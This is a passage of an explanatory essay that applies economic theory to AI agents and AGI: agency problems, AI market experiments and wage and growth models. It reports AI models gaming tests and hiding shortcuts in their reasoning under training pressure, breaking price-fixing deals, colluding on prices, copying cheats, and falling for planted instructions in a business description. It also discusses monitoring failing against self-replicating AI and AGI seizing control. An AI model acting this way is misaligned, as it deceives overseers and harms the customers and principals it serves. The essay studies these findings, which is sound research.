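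The teacher example supports Hanson, because students don't lose when the teacher's willing effort doubles from 10 to 20. The value to them rises from 5 to 10 under a fixed wage and stays at 0 under payment for test skills. The ranking example supports Christiano, because a system able to go past the midway stage to the end leaves the company worse off. The company in that example never changes its instructions, but human employers usually can, and competition among agents makes it easier to replace a bad one.

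Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the dispute in 2020 and concluded that the economic literature doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but doesn't help much in judging how likely it is. Economists have rarely modelled a principal with a far more capable agent, and small changes to their assumptions can change their conclusions. They typically assume that somebody can enforce the contract and that the agent works because the principal pays it. Carlier and Davidson also thought agency rent was too narrow a measure of what could go wrong, since an agent might do a lot of harm without earning much from it.

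The assumption about pay looks especially doubtful for language models. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models wrote no better when winning would fund an outcome they preferred.

Hanson answered that real principals often fail to foresee what their agents might do. If this caused large problems that the standard models couldn't explain, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He thought anyone who considers AI a special case should explain what makes it different or supply the missing model. This is a fair challenge, but human principals have protections that may not carry over to AI. A child ruler, for example, has relatives, judges and rival ministers who understand what a dishonest minister might do.

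### When nobody can follow the agent's reasoning

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI could weaken this kind of protection. In ordinary agency models, the agent knows facts that the principal doesn't, such as how hard it worked, but both describe the world in the same terms. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, an AI can predict how people will respond, while people systematically misread the AI because they can't translate its way of deciding into their own concepts. For example, when the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win.

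Asymmetric understanding would weaken the usual remedies. An audit helps only if the auditor can interpret the results. Asking an AI to explain a decision may not help, because the explanation comes from the same opaque process as the decision and could be unreliable. Economists usually answer the Lucas critique by modelling people's underlying aims instead of their past behaviour, but this would also fail if economists couldn't recognise an AI's aims.

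People do safely use some things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But Brunnermeier points out that aspirin has stable effects and doesn't adapt to the people testing it, whereas an AI agent might adapt to them.

Brunnermeier offers this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not as a forecast. Asymmetric understanding can be temporary, as when Go players later worked out why AlphaGo's move was good. The scenario also requires an AI that understands people well, so it doesn't cover a system whose errors are mostly random.

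Some predictions from agency theory don't require anyone to follow the agent's reasoning. The school only has to know that the teacher can shift effort away from what the tests don't measure. Brunnermeier also cites a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about a principal who doesn't know everything the agent could do and wants to guard against the worst case. The best contract in Carroll's model pays the agent a fixed share of output. That may be useful advice for hiring people, but it again assumes an agent that works for pay.

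### Pressure on written reasoning

A training run at Google came close to testing the multitask model. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the user needs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that put direct pressure on this reasoning, apparently by scoring it.

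Developers want a model to take fewer shortcuts and to record honestly any it still takes. If the scoring penalizes shortcuts that appear in its reasoning, the model can raise its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework allows for both, because it includes agents who manipulate a measure, for example by adjusting the accounts. If a shortcut still earns a reward, leaving a few words out of the reasoning is easier than giving up the shortcut. This prediction resembles Yudkowsky's regulation example, in which someone who can no longer make money one way looks for another.

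The run wasn't part of any production model, and it had these results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But the 61% figure exaggerates how much the model concealed. If shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model apparently used far fewer telltale words but still mentioned most of its shortcuts in some way.

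The direction of the changes fits the multitask model, but there are other possible explanations. A model might stop writing about a shortcut once it has practised it enough. However, Google found that mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline, though it is only one comparison. The model may also have begun to describe shortcuts in words that Google's detection method didn't recognise, in which case it was hiding less than the figures suggest. The rise in shortcuts may have a separate cause, since a model rewarded for shortcuts will tend to learn more of them with or without pressure on its reasoning.

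The result also doesn't show that the model weighed costs and benefits as the teacher does. Suppose each round of training multiplies how often a behaviour occurs by its score, which is 1 for a shortcut the model doesn't mention and 0.5 for one it does. If 11 of every 100 shortcuts go unmentioned at the start, 20% do after one round and 33% after two, even if the model has no intention to hide anything. This applies Alchian's argument about firms to what a model writes.

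Whichever explanation is right, developers have a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, because it gives up an incentive in order to protect something that is hard to measure in any other way. In its written reasoning at the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of the shortcuts Google identified. This suggests that an AI's account of itself can be more useful than Brunnermeier fears, at least until training puts pressure on it.

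*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The drop is good news if the testers checked the finished work for cheating, but much weaker evidence of improvement if they relied on what the models wrote about their work.

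## Do markets of AI agents behave as supply and demand predicts?

Researchers can test supply and demand directly on AI agents by running laboratory markets like Smith's. Since 2023 they have put language models into auctions, pricing contests and simulated marketplaces. The models usually manage to trade, but prices often settle above or below the predicted level, for reasons that vary by type of market.

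### Language models in a double auction

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's first market with language models in place of people, keeping his 11 buyers, 11 sellers and equilibrium price of $2.00. In each of five rounds, a computer picked traders at random up to 300 times. Each time, the chosen trader could improve on the best bid or offer so far or accept one from the other side. All 22 traders in a market were copies of the same model, told to maximise profit. The researchers ran each market ten times and averaged the results.

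| Traders | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, first round | Last round | Share of possible gain achieved, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's market) | 11.8% | 3.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, moved steadily towards equilibrium as people do. Gode and Sunder's zero-intelligence traders achieved about 99% of the possible gain in markets with different rules. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that a lack of intelligence did not hold the language models back.

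The models mostly held out for too much, usually improving on the last bid or offer by a single cent. If the best bid and the best offer start $1 apart, traders who move a cent at a time need about 100 turns to make one trade, so 300 turns allow only three trades, compared with six at equilibrium. GPT-5.4 traders rarely accepted an offer until the gap had almost closed, and they averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round.

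This is poor maximising, because a buyer who values a unit at $3.00 and sees an offer of $2.20 can gain 80 cents at once. Waiting to save one more cent is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the trade is below about 1.2%. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades, but they point out that a slow market wastes gains until it reaches equilibrium. They never shifted supply or demand during a market, so the experiment doesn't show whether prices would move in the predicted direction after a tax.

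Markets for assets that traders can resell depart from the model in another way. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded an asset for 20 rounds. On average, the price rose above the asset's fundamental value, meaning what its future payments were worth, and then fell back. This happened whether the traders were all the same model or a mixture of models. Human traders often produce the same bubbles in laboratories, and the textbook model fails to predict them for either group.

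### Two sellers and a high price

With only two sellers, each can move the price, so economists replace the competitive equilibrium with a Nash equilibrium, in which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing products over 300 periods. The models could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

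Each unit cost 1 to make. The Nash price for a single period was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. When the researchers ran the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79 over the last 50 periods.

The study's demand formula shows why a seller might keep its price up:

| Prices | First seller's profit per period | Second seller's profit per period |
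|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First seller cuts to 1.60 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The first seller gains about 7 in the period when it cuts its price. If the other retaliates and both end up at 1.47, the first seller loses more than 11 in every later period. Economists have long known that two perfectly rational sellers can sustain high prices in this way if they care enough about the future. The result contradicts the assumption that each seller is too small to affect the price, but it is consistent with sellers being rational.

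Struski and colleagues warn that a high price alone doesn't prove collusion, because markets of language models may miss the competitive price even without it. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence of collusion. They reran their GPT-4 experiments from earlier points, after replacing a model's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the model set substantially higher prices.

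The wording of the instructions also affected prices. One version instructed GPT-4 not to undermine profitability, and another included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the Nash level with both, but much higher with the first. The reminder added no new information, since GPT-4 answered correctly in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

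Fish and colleagues also tested the prediction that sellers who care less about the future will charge less, because later retaliation matters less to them. Experiments with people have found this effect, but it did not appear with the models. Their average price was 1.685 when the instructions said that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and 1.689 without that statement. The models even wrote about price wars more often when given the statement. However, the instructions didn't say how much better earlier profit was, so a patient seller could have followed them without changing its price.

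### Agreements between sellers

Sellers can keep prices high more easily when they can talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language models acting as sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages. Mixing different models did not always reduce collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market among themselves.

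In 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms. According to an account quoted by Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

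Economists expect sellers both to agree on a price and to cheat on the agreement. Suppose 300 customers always buy the cheapest drink. Three sellers charging $2.15 would split the customers and make a profit of $65 each, but if one cut its price to $2.14, it would serve all 300 and make $192. Such agreements tend to last only if the members can punish a cheat. Price-fixing may be common among AI sellers, at least in simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

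### Shoppers that take the first offer

The textbook model also assumes that buyers compare prices and take the best one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market where AI assistants shopped for customers and other AI agents answered for the businesses. A customer might want, for example, a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

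Assistants did worse when they had to do their own searching, and longer lists of search results made this worse still. With 100 results instead of 3, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The assistants also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues suspect the two findings are connected, because an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

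This habit can keep prices high without any collusion. Suppose two restaurants each charge $10 for a meal that costs them $6, and they split 100 customers equally, so each makes $200. If all the customers compare prices, a restaurant that cuts its price to $9 wins all 100 and makes $300. Now suppose 80 customers take whichever offer arrives first, and each restaurant is first for half of them. A restaurant that cuts its price to $9 gains only the 10 customers who compare prices and would otherwise have gone to the other restaurant. It then serves 60 people and makes $180, which is less than it made at $10, so it would gain more by answering faster than by cutting its price.

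The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A marketplace could also collect offers for a minute and release them together, so that no business could win by being first.

When a business hid instructions in its description telling assistants to choose it, those running on GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent it all their payments. In the textbook model, sellers can influence buyers only through prices and products.

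### Bargaining and shopkeeping

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained to buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend and could not intervene once trading began. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The company also ran versions in which some employees had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

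With only one such bicycle and one interested buyer, supply and demand predicts little more than a price between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Within that range, the price depends on bargaining skill. Competition normally protects weak bargainers because they can go elsewhere, but they have to notice a bad deal before they look for a better one. Employees rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair.

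Hadfield and Koh suggest that people might give their agents tougher and tougher aims, until the agents fail to agree on deals that would benefit both sides. For example, two agents that each insist on 60% of the gain can't reach a deal. In Project Deal, however, telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Training agents to bargain hard might have more effect than telling them to.

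In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and did not pursue profit ruthlessly. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models, better tools and a requirement to check costs before quoting a price made the shop more profitable. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

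Anthropic kept the shop open through its losses, so Alchian's argument gives no reason to expect its shopkeeper to behave like a surviving business. But the vending simulations put AI sellers in direct competition. Anthropic's models have given away profit in one setting and fixed prices in the other, so a forecaster who assumed they had the same attitude to profit in both would be wrong about at least one.

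### When mistakes don't cancel out

AI shoppers could also bring markets closer to the textbook model of supply and demand, since they can compare prices with less effort than people can. But they won't always know what their owners want. Hadfield and Koh point out that these mistakes don't distort market prices if each shopper is too small to affect the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The second condition is doubtful when many shoppers are copies of one model.

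Suppose the amount each agent buys differs from what its owner wants by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of r, the average error of n agents has a standard deviation of 10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

| Number of agents | Typical average error if errors are independent | If the correlation is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.07 |
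| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5.00 |

With independent errors, a larger market is more accurate. With even a modest correlation, adding more agents soon makes almost no difference.

Suppose that most buyers in the first section's salt market use the same AI model, and that it overestimates how much salt they need. Demand rises from Q = 100 − 2P to Q = 112 − 2P, and the price rises from 20 to 22 although nobody needs more salt. Sellers then produce 68 thousand sacks instead of 60 thousand.

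Even Becker's argument about budgets depends on shoppers choosing independently. If his random shoppers were all copies that made the same choice, the market would have a 25% chance of buying more of a good after its price doubled, instead of almost no chance.

Agents that start out different can become alike by imitating each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with AI programmers. Each agent got a problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and its instructions forbade cheating. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

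Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be right. An "accepted" label seems to act as permission, and the cheat itself shows agents a method that works. Copying what works is often sensible, and Alchian expected good business practices to spread partly this way, but here it spread whatever satisfied a faulty test.

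Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of them cheated on the next problem. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These were programming tasks rather than trades, so the percentages can't be applied to markets. But an agent that can see its rivals' prices and profits has similar opportunities to copy them.

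Shared dispositions can weaken firms as well as markets. Hadfield and Koh list firm size, market power and the fragility of the wider economy among the things AI agents inside firms might change. In one small example, Project Vend, Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager to stop it from being too generous, but the manager ran on the same model and shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. If a worker and a manager each miss 10% of bad decisions, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% when they miss the same ones.

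### Can prices control AI that builds more AI?

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether competition can control AI systems that produce more of themselves. In their model, firms buy machines and electricity. The AI in each machine divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people, and the new machines inherit the same AI. Each machine is used up in production, so in the efficient economy it builds exactly one replacement and the rest of its output goes to people.

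Suppose an error creates an AI that builds slightly more machines and fewer goods. If buyers can tell exactly which AI a machine has, machines with the faulty AI sell for less. By the usual argument for markets, firms then earn less by running these machines, so they run them less, and the faulty AI dies out.

Ely and Szentes then let buyers see only an imperfect signal of a machine's output. They prove that, however accurate the signal is, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing. This is because smaller errors are harder to detect, so as errors shrink, the market's penalty falls faster than the advantage of building extra machines.

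Suppose an AI that builds a fraction x more machines gains x in growth per generation but loses 100x² to the market.

| Extra machines built | Gain in growth | Market penalty | What happens to the faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% | Dies out |
| 2% | 2% | 4% | Dies out |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | Spreads |

A more accurate signal might raise the penalty to 10,000x², but an AI that built only 0.005% more machines would still spread. Once it had taken over, another small error could spread in the same way, and the losses to people would add up.

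Even a slight departure from the assumption of perfect transparency therefore reverses the conclusion. But the theorem doesn't cover how long the reversal takes. In this illustration, the fastest-spreading error would take about 5,500 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of all machines, or about 550,000 with the more accurate signal. Better monitoring could give people a lot of time even though it wouldn't change the final equilibrium.

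The model also lets people respond only through the prices they pay and how much they use each machine. Real firms could inspect an AI's code, and governments could restrict how it reproduces. A firm could also install the original software on every new machine instead of letting the old machine pass on its copy, which would remove the inheritance that allows errors to spread.

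## What happens when AGI labour is put into a supply-and-demand diagram?

Ely and Szentes ask what the machines would produce. Economists more often ask what AGI would do to wages, and an obvious first step is to draw a supply-and-demand diagram for labour. A forecaster can use the same diagram to predict that pay will halve or rise by half, depending on which line they think AGI will move.

### One diagram, two forecasts

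The first section's salt market becomes a labour market if P is the price of an hour of work in dollars and Q is the number of hours in millions. Employers' demand is still Q = 100 − 2P and workers' supply is still Q = −20 + 4P, so the wage is $20 an hour and people work 60 million hours. We then assume that AGI can do every job as well as a person, so employers pay the same for an hour of either.

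One forecaster adds AGI's 60 million extra hours of labour to supply, while another adds 60 million hours to demand because new workers also start companies and find new things worth doing.

| What AGI changes | Price of an hour | Hours worked by people and AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 |
| Supply rises by 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Demand rises by 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Both rise by 60 | 20 | 120 |

We can safely predict that more work gets done, because this happens in every case. The price changes by one sixth of the difference between the shifts in supply and demand, but the diagram doesn't show which shift is larger.

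### Byrnes's trilemma

Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argued that economists have good evidence for both forecasts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, started from three principles:

- **Labour keeps its value.** When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do.
- **Products get cheaper.** When demand for a product grows, its price may rise for a while, but manufacturers expand and learn to make it at lower cost.
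- **Growth has limits.** The world economy does not keep growing by far more than 100% a year.

He uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company. This bundle is a worker, so the first principle implies that its price will stay high, but it is also a manufactured product, so the second implies that its price will fall.

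Byrnes saw three possible outcomes. If the price of AGI is high, manufacturers can make huge profits by producing more of it, so supply grows quickly. If the price is low, businesses can make huge profits by finding new uses for it, so demand grows quickly. If the price is in between, both grow quickly. In all three cases the amount of AGI and the economy grow explosively, which contradicts the third principle, so anyone who believes all three principles has to give up at least one.

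A reader objected that Byrnes had confused shifts of the curves with movements along them. In the usual analysis, AGI shifts both curves to the right, and the price depends on which shift is stronger, as in the table above. Byrnes reworded the post to make clear that his principles are about shifts, but he rejected the idea of a single shift followed by a new equilibrium. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive until manufacturers built more factories, and then the price would fall back. The sock market settles because demand stays at its new level while supply catches up. With AGI, more supply leads to new uses, which make it profitable to build more AGI.

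This race could still produce a steady price. Suppose that each year supply moves right by 3 million hours for every dollar of the price, and demand moves right by 3 million hours for every dollar the price is below $40. At $10, supply moves by 30 million hours a year and demand by 90 million, so the price rises until it reaches $20. Both curves then move by 60 million hours a year, and the price stays at $20 while the amount of work grows without end. If manufacturers could expand three times as fast, the price would settle at $10 instead. So Byrnes is right that the quantity never settles, but the price might, at a level that depends on how fast each curve moves, which nobody has measured.

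He guesses the price will be low. He thinks the computing and electricity for an hour of AGI would probably cost well under $0.10, and that people who had to compete at that price couldn't earn enough to eat.

Other readers pointed out that whether the value of labour is "high" or "low" depends on the unit of measurement. If the economy grows a hundredfold while the amount of rice an hour's pay can buy only doubles, pay has still fallen by 98% relative to the size of the economy.

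### What a human hour would be worth

Economists who expect people to keep well-paid jobs often appeal to comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can focus on the work that requires it to give up the least other output.

Suppose an hour of AGI produces 100 units of code or 20 units of care, and an hour of human work produces 1 unit of code or 2 of care. The AGI is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of code for every unit of care. If the number of AGI hours is fixed, a person who provides 2 units of care frees enough AGI time to produce 10 units of code, so an hour of human care is worth up to 10 units of code. Without AGI, the person could have produced only 1 unit of code in that hour, so the AGI may have made them much richer.

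Now suppose anyone can get another hour of AGI for 3 units of code. That hour provides 20 units of care, so the 2 units a person provides in an hour would cost 0.3 units of code from an AGI. Nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour of care, so the person would do better to write code and earn 1 unit an hour. The theory of comparative advantage is still correct, but the fixed supply of AGI was a critical assumption.

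The researcher Jan Kulveit made the same objection in 2026. A person who does one job gives up the chance to do another, but the owner of an AGI can start a second copy, so the relevant cost is the cost of running that copy. Kulveit added that when work is worth very little, hiring anyone to do it may not be worth the trouble.

But we can't assume that AGI will be cheap. In the example, an hour of AGI costs 3 units of code and can produce 100, so buyers will bid up the price unless manufacturers increase supply to match demand. Byrnes imagined a witch who destroys nearly all the world's chips and allows only one new chip a day. Companies would then bid the price of computing up to what its most profitable use could earn, and AGI would not be a cheap alternative to people.

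A low price for AGI doesn't by itself make people poorer than they were before AGI. A person who earns 1 unit of code can now buy almost 7 units of care, compared with the 2 they could have provided themselves. They become poorer if they need something scarce that AGI can use more profitably. If their desk space could hold machines that earn 5 units of code an hour, they can't afford the rent by writing 1 unit of code. Byrnes's prediction that people couldn't afford to eat therefore depends on the prices of land, energy and food as well as the price of AGI.

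### What the published models hold fixed

Published models of AI and the economy produce very different forecasts, largely because they hold different things fixed. Examples include Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity, Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and Robin Hanson's 1998 model of workers that can be copied.

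| Model | What changes in the model | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI takes over a small share of existing tasks | Productivity rises by less than 1% in ten years |
| Korinek and Suh | Automation races against the building of machines | Wages may rise for years, but collapse if machines can do every task |
| Restrepo | Computing power grows without limit | Total wages don't fall, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero |
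| Hanson | New computers become skilled workers almost at once | The economy doubles every month to a year |

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of output that comes from tasks affected by AI by the average saving in those tasks. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, he starts from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and counts only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6%. A saving of roughly 15% on these tasks raises productivity by about 0.7% over a decade. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give a 25% gain.

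Byrnes complains that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. He objects that Acemoglu assumes, without saying so, that nobody will develop AI far beyond today's language models within ten years. Byrnes accepts that this might be true, but thinks such an important assumption belongs at the start of Acemoglu's paper. His estimate may be reasonable for the AI that existed in 2024, but it isn't a forecast about AGI.

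Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the easier tasks first, and people do the rest. The economy needs every kind of task, so having more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable, while automation squeezes workers into fewer tasks. Their formula and starting values give the following wages, in units of output:

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 4.6 units of machinery | Wage with 20 units |
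|---|---|---|
| 61% (starting point) | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 3.43 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 3.86 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 80% automation, wages are either less than half or almost three times their starting level, depending on how many machines people have built. At 100%, the number of machines no longer affects wages, because a worker's labour is worth only as much as that of the machine that could replace them.

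In one simulation, where AGI arrives after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. If AGI arrives after five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages fall, then start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

Two additions to the model push wages in opposite directions. If production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on machinery, even when some tasks always remain for people. If society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything.

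Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy and logistics might be bottlenecks, and hospitality might be supplementary. He shows that AGI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If people provided all the care and AGI wrote all the code, the amount of code would keep growing while the amount of care stayed the same, and an economy that needed both would stop growing. AGI therefore has to provide care too, and the computing it uses to do so determines what human care is worth.

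In the earlier example, this keeps the human wage at 10 units of code an hour, because an hour of AGI labour always earns the full 100 units it could produce. People receive 9% of all income when there is one hour of AGI labour for every human hour, and 0.1% when there are 100, although their hourly wage is the same in both cases.

Pascual Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower wages than before AGI. If they could produce more by themselves, they could move to a zone without AGI and work as they used to, so an efficient economy would already pay them at least what they could earn there. Individual workers can still lose, especially if computing is plentiful and a breakthrough suddenly automates the last task that only they could do.

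Restrepo acknowledges that this protection depends on labour and computing being the only scarce resources. This assumption explains why his conclusion differs from Korinek and Suh's. In their model, people already work with machines before AGI, so workers who moved to a separate zone would have to pay for machines that AGI could also use.

Newer work focuses on the period before AI can do everything. The Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which output is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a worker splits 10 hours equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Output is 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does the first task with a quality of 5, the worker can spend all 10 hours on the second, and output doubles to 50. Labour income can therefore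 rise when AI automates part of a job. The advantage disappears if a machine can also do the second task.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a limit on how much AI work people can use. People and AI agents compete directly for work with measurable results, but the agents' work counts towards output only if somebody can verify it. Suppose people do 100 hours of such work and agents could do 10,000. If 1% of the agents' work is verifiable, people do half the work that counts. If 50% is verifiable, people do about 2%, with the same number of agents.

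### Would growth speed up?

Robin Hanson's copyable workers are software emulations of scanned human brains. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a new computer could then become a skilled worker almost immediately, whereas a human takes decades to raise and train. Hanson also based his forecast on history. Farming and industry each brought much faster growth, so another jump would fit the pattern.

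Yudkowsky applied the Lucas critique to extrapolations of this kind. All past technological progress came from human brains of roughly the same design, so the trend may not hold if the researchers change. His example was Moore's law, in the loose form that computers double in speed every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this literally, since physical limits would prevent it, but he believed faster researchers would make faster progress.

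Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's forecast counted additional minds but not faster, larger or better-designed ones. He accepted that every model leaves out important things, but argued that Hanson's omissions all made the forecast too low. He conceded that he could predict the direction of the error but not its size.

In Restrepo's model, AGI speeds up growth without causing an explosion. Output grows at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30%. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and justifies it by past trends such as Moore's law, a step Yudkowsky criticised. In Korinek and Suh's model, people build machines out of the economy's own output. Full automation alone leads to growth of 18% a year. If machines also automate enough research,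 growth accelerates without limit and wages rise with output. Whether a model predicts an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether AGI can speed up its own supply of machines and ideas.

The economist Philip Trammell, in an interview with Epoch AI, warned that the usual model of research can overestimate or underestimate growth. It sets no limit on how much faster research goes as more researchers join, but even an infinite number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, which suggests slower growth than the model predicts. People also work together inefficiently, partly because each understands only a small part of a project. If developers built larger AI minds that don't have this problem, growth would be faster than the model predicts.

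According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Trammell and Anton Korinek found in a 2023 survey that output could rise rapidly while wages and labour's share of income fall, depending on automation, capital accumulation and how easily machines can replace people.

### Does economics training mislead?

In August 2025 Byrnes argued that learning economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. He listed four habits that he thought economics courses instil:

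1. Treating AGI as "capital", like a machine tool, when it would also have many properties of labour.
2. Assuming that every market can reach an equilibrium.
3. Treating growth in GDP as a measure of how much the world changes.
4. Thinking about trade that benefits both sides and forgetting that one side might simply take what it wants.

The first two criticisms don't work well against the models of AGI above. Hanson, Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh all allow machines to do whole tasks without human help, and in their models supply and demand can balance at each moment while output keeps growing.

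Trammell supports the third with an imaginary economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles GDP, so GDP can grow without limit. Yet many people would not swap a modern standard of living for any number of horses. GDP growth therefore can't measure how much life has improved when the main change is new products.

Byrnes considers the fourth criticism the most important, and it applies to all these models. Economics shows that trade is better than isolation for a self-interested agent, but not that trade is better than theft. A zone without AGI protects workers only if nobody can take it from them. Byrnes mainly expects AGI to seize control, which would make wage forecasts irrelevant.

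The claim about training is weaker because Byrnes based it on reading and talking to economists, not on comparing people before and after a course. He also accepted that many people outside economics dismiss AGI. Several readers thought the real disagreement was about how capable AI will become, and one noted that the economist Tyler Cowen had already rejected the idea that AI is simply more labour, more capital or better technology.

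### Which conclusions would change?

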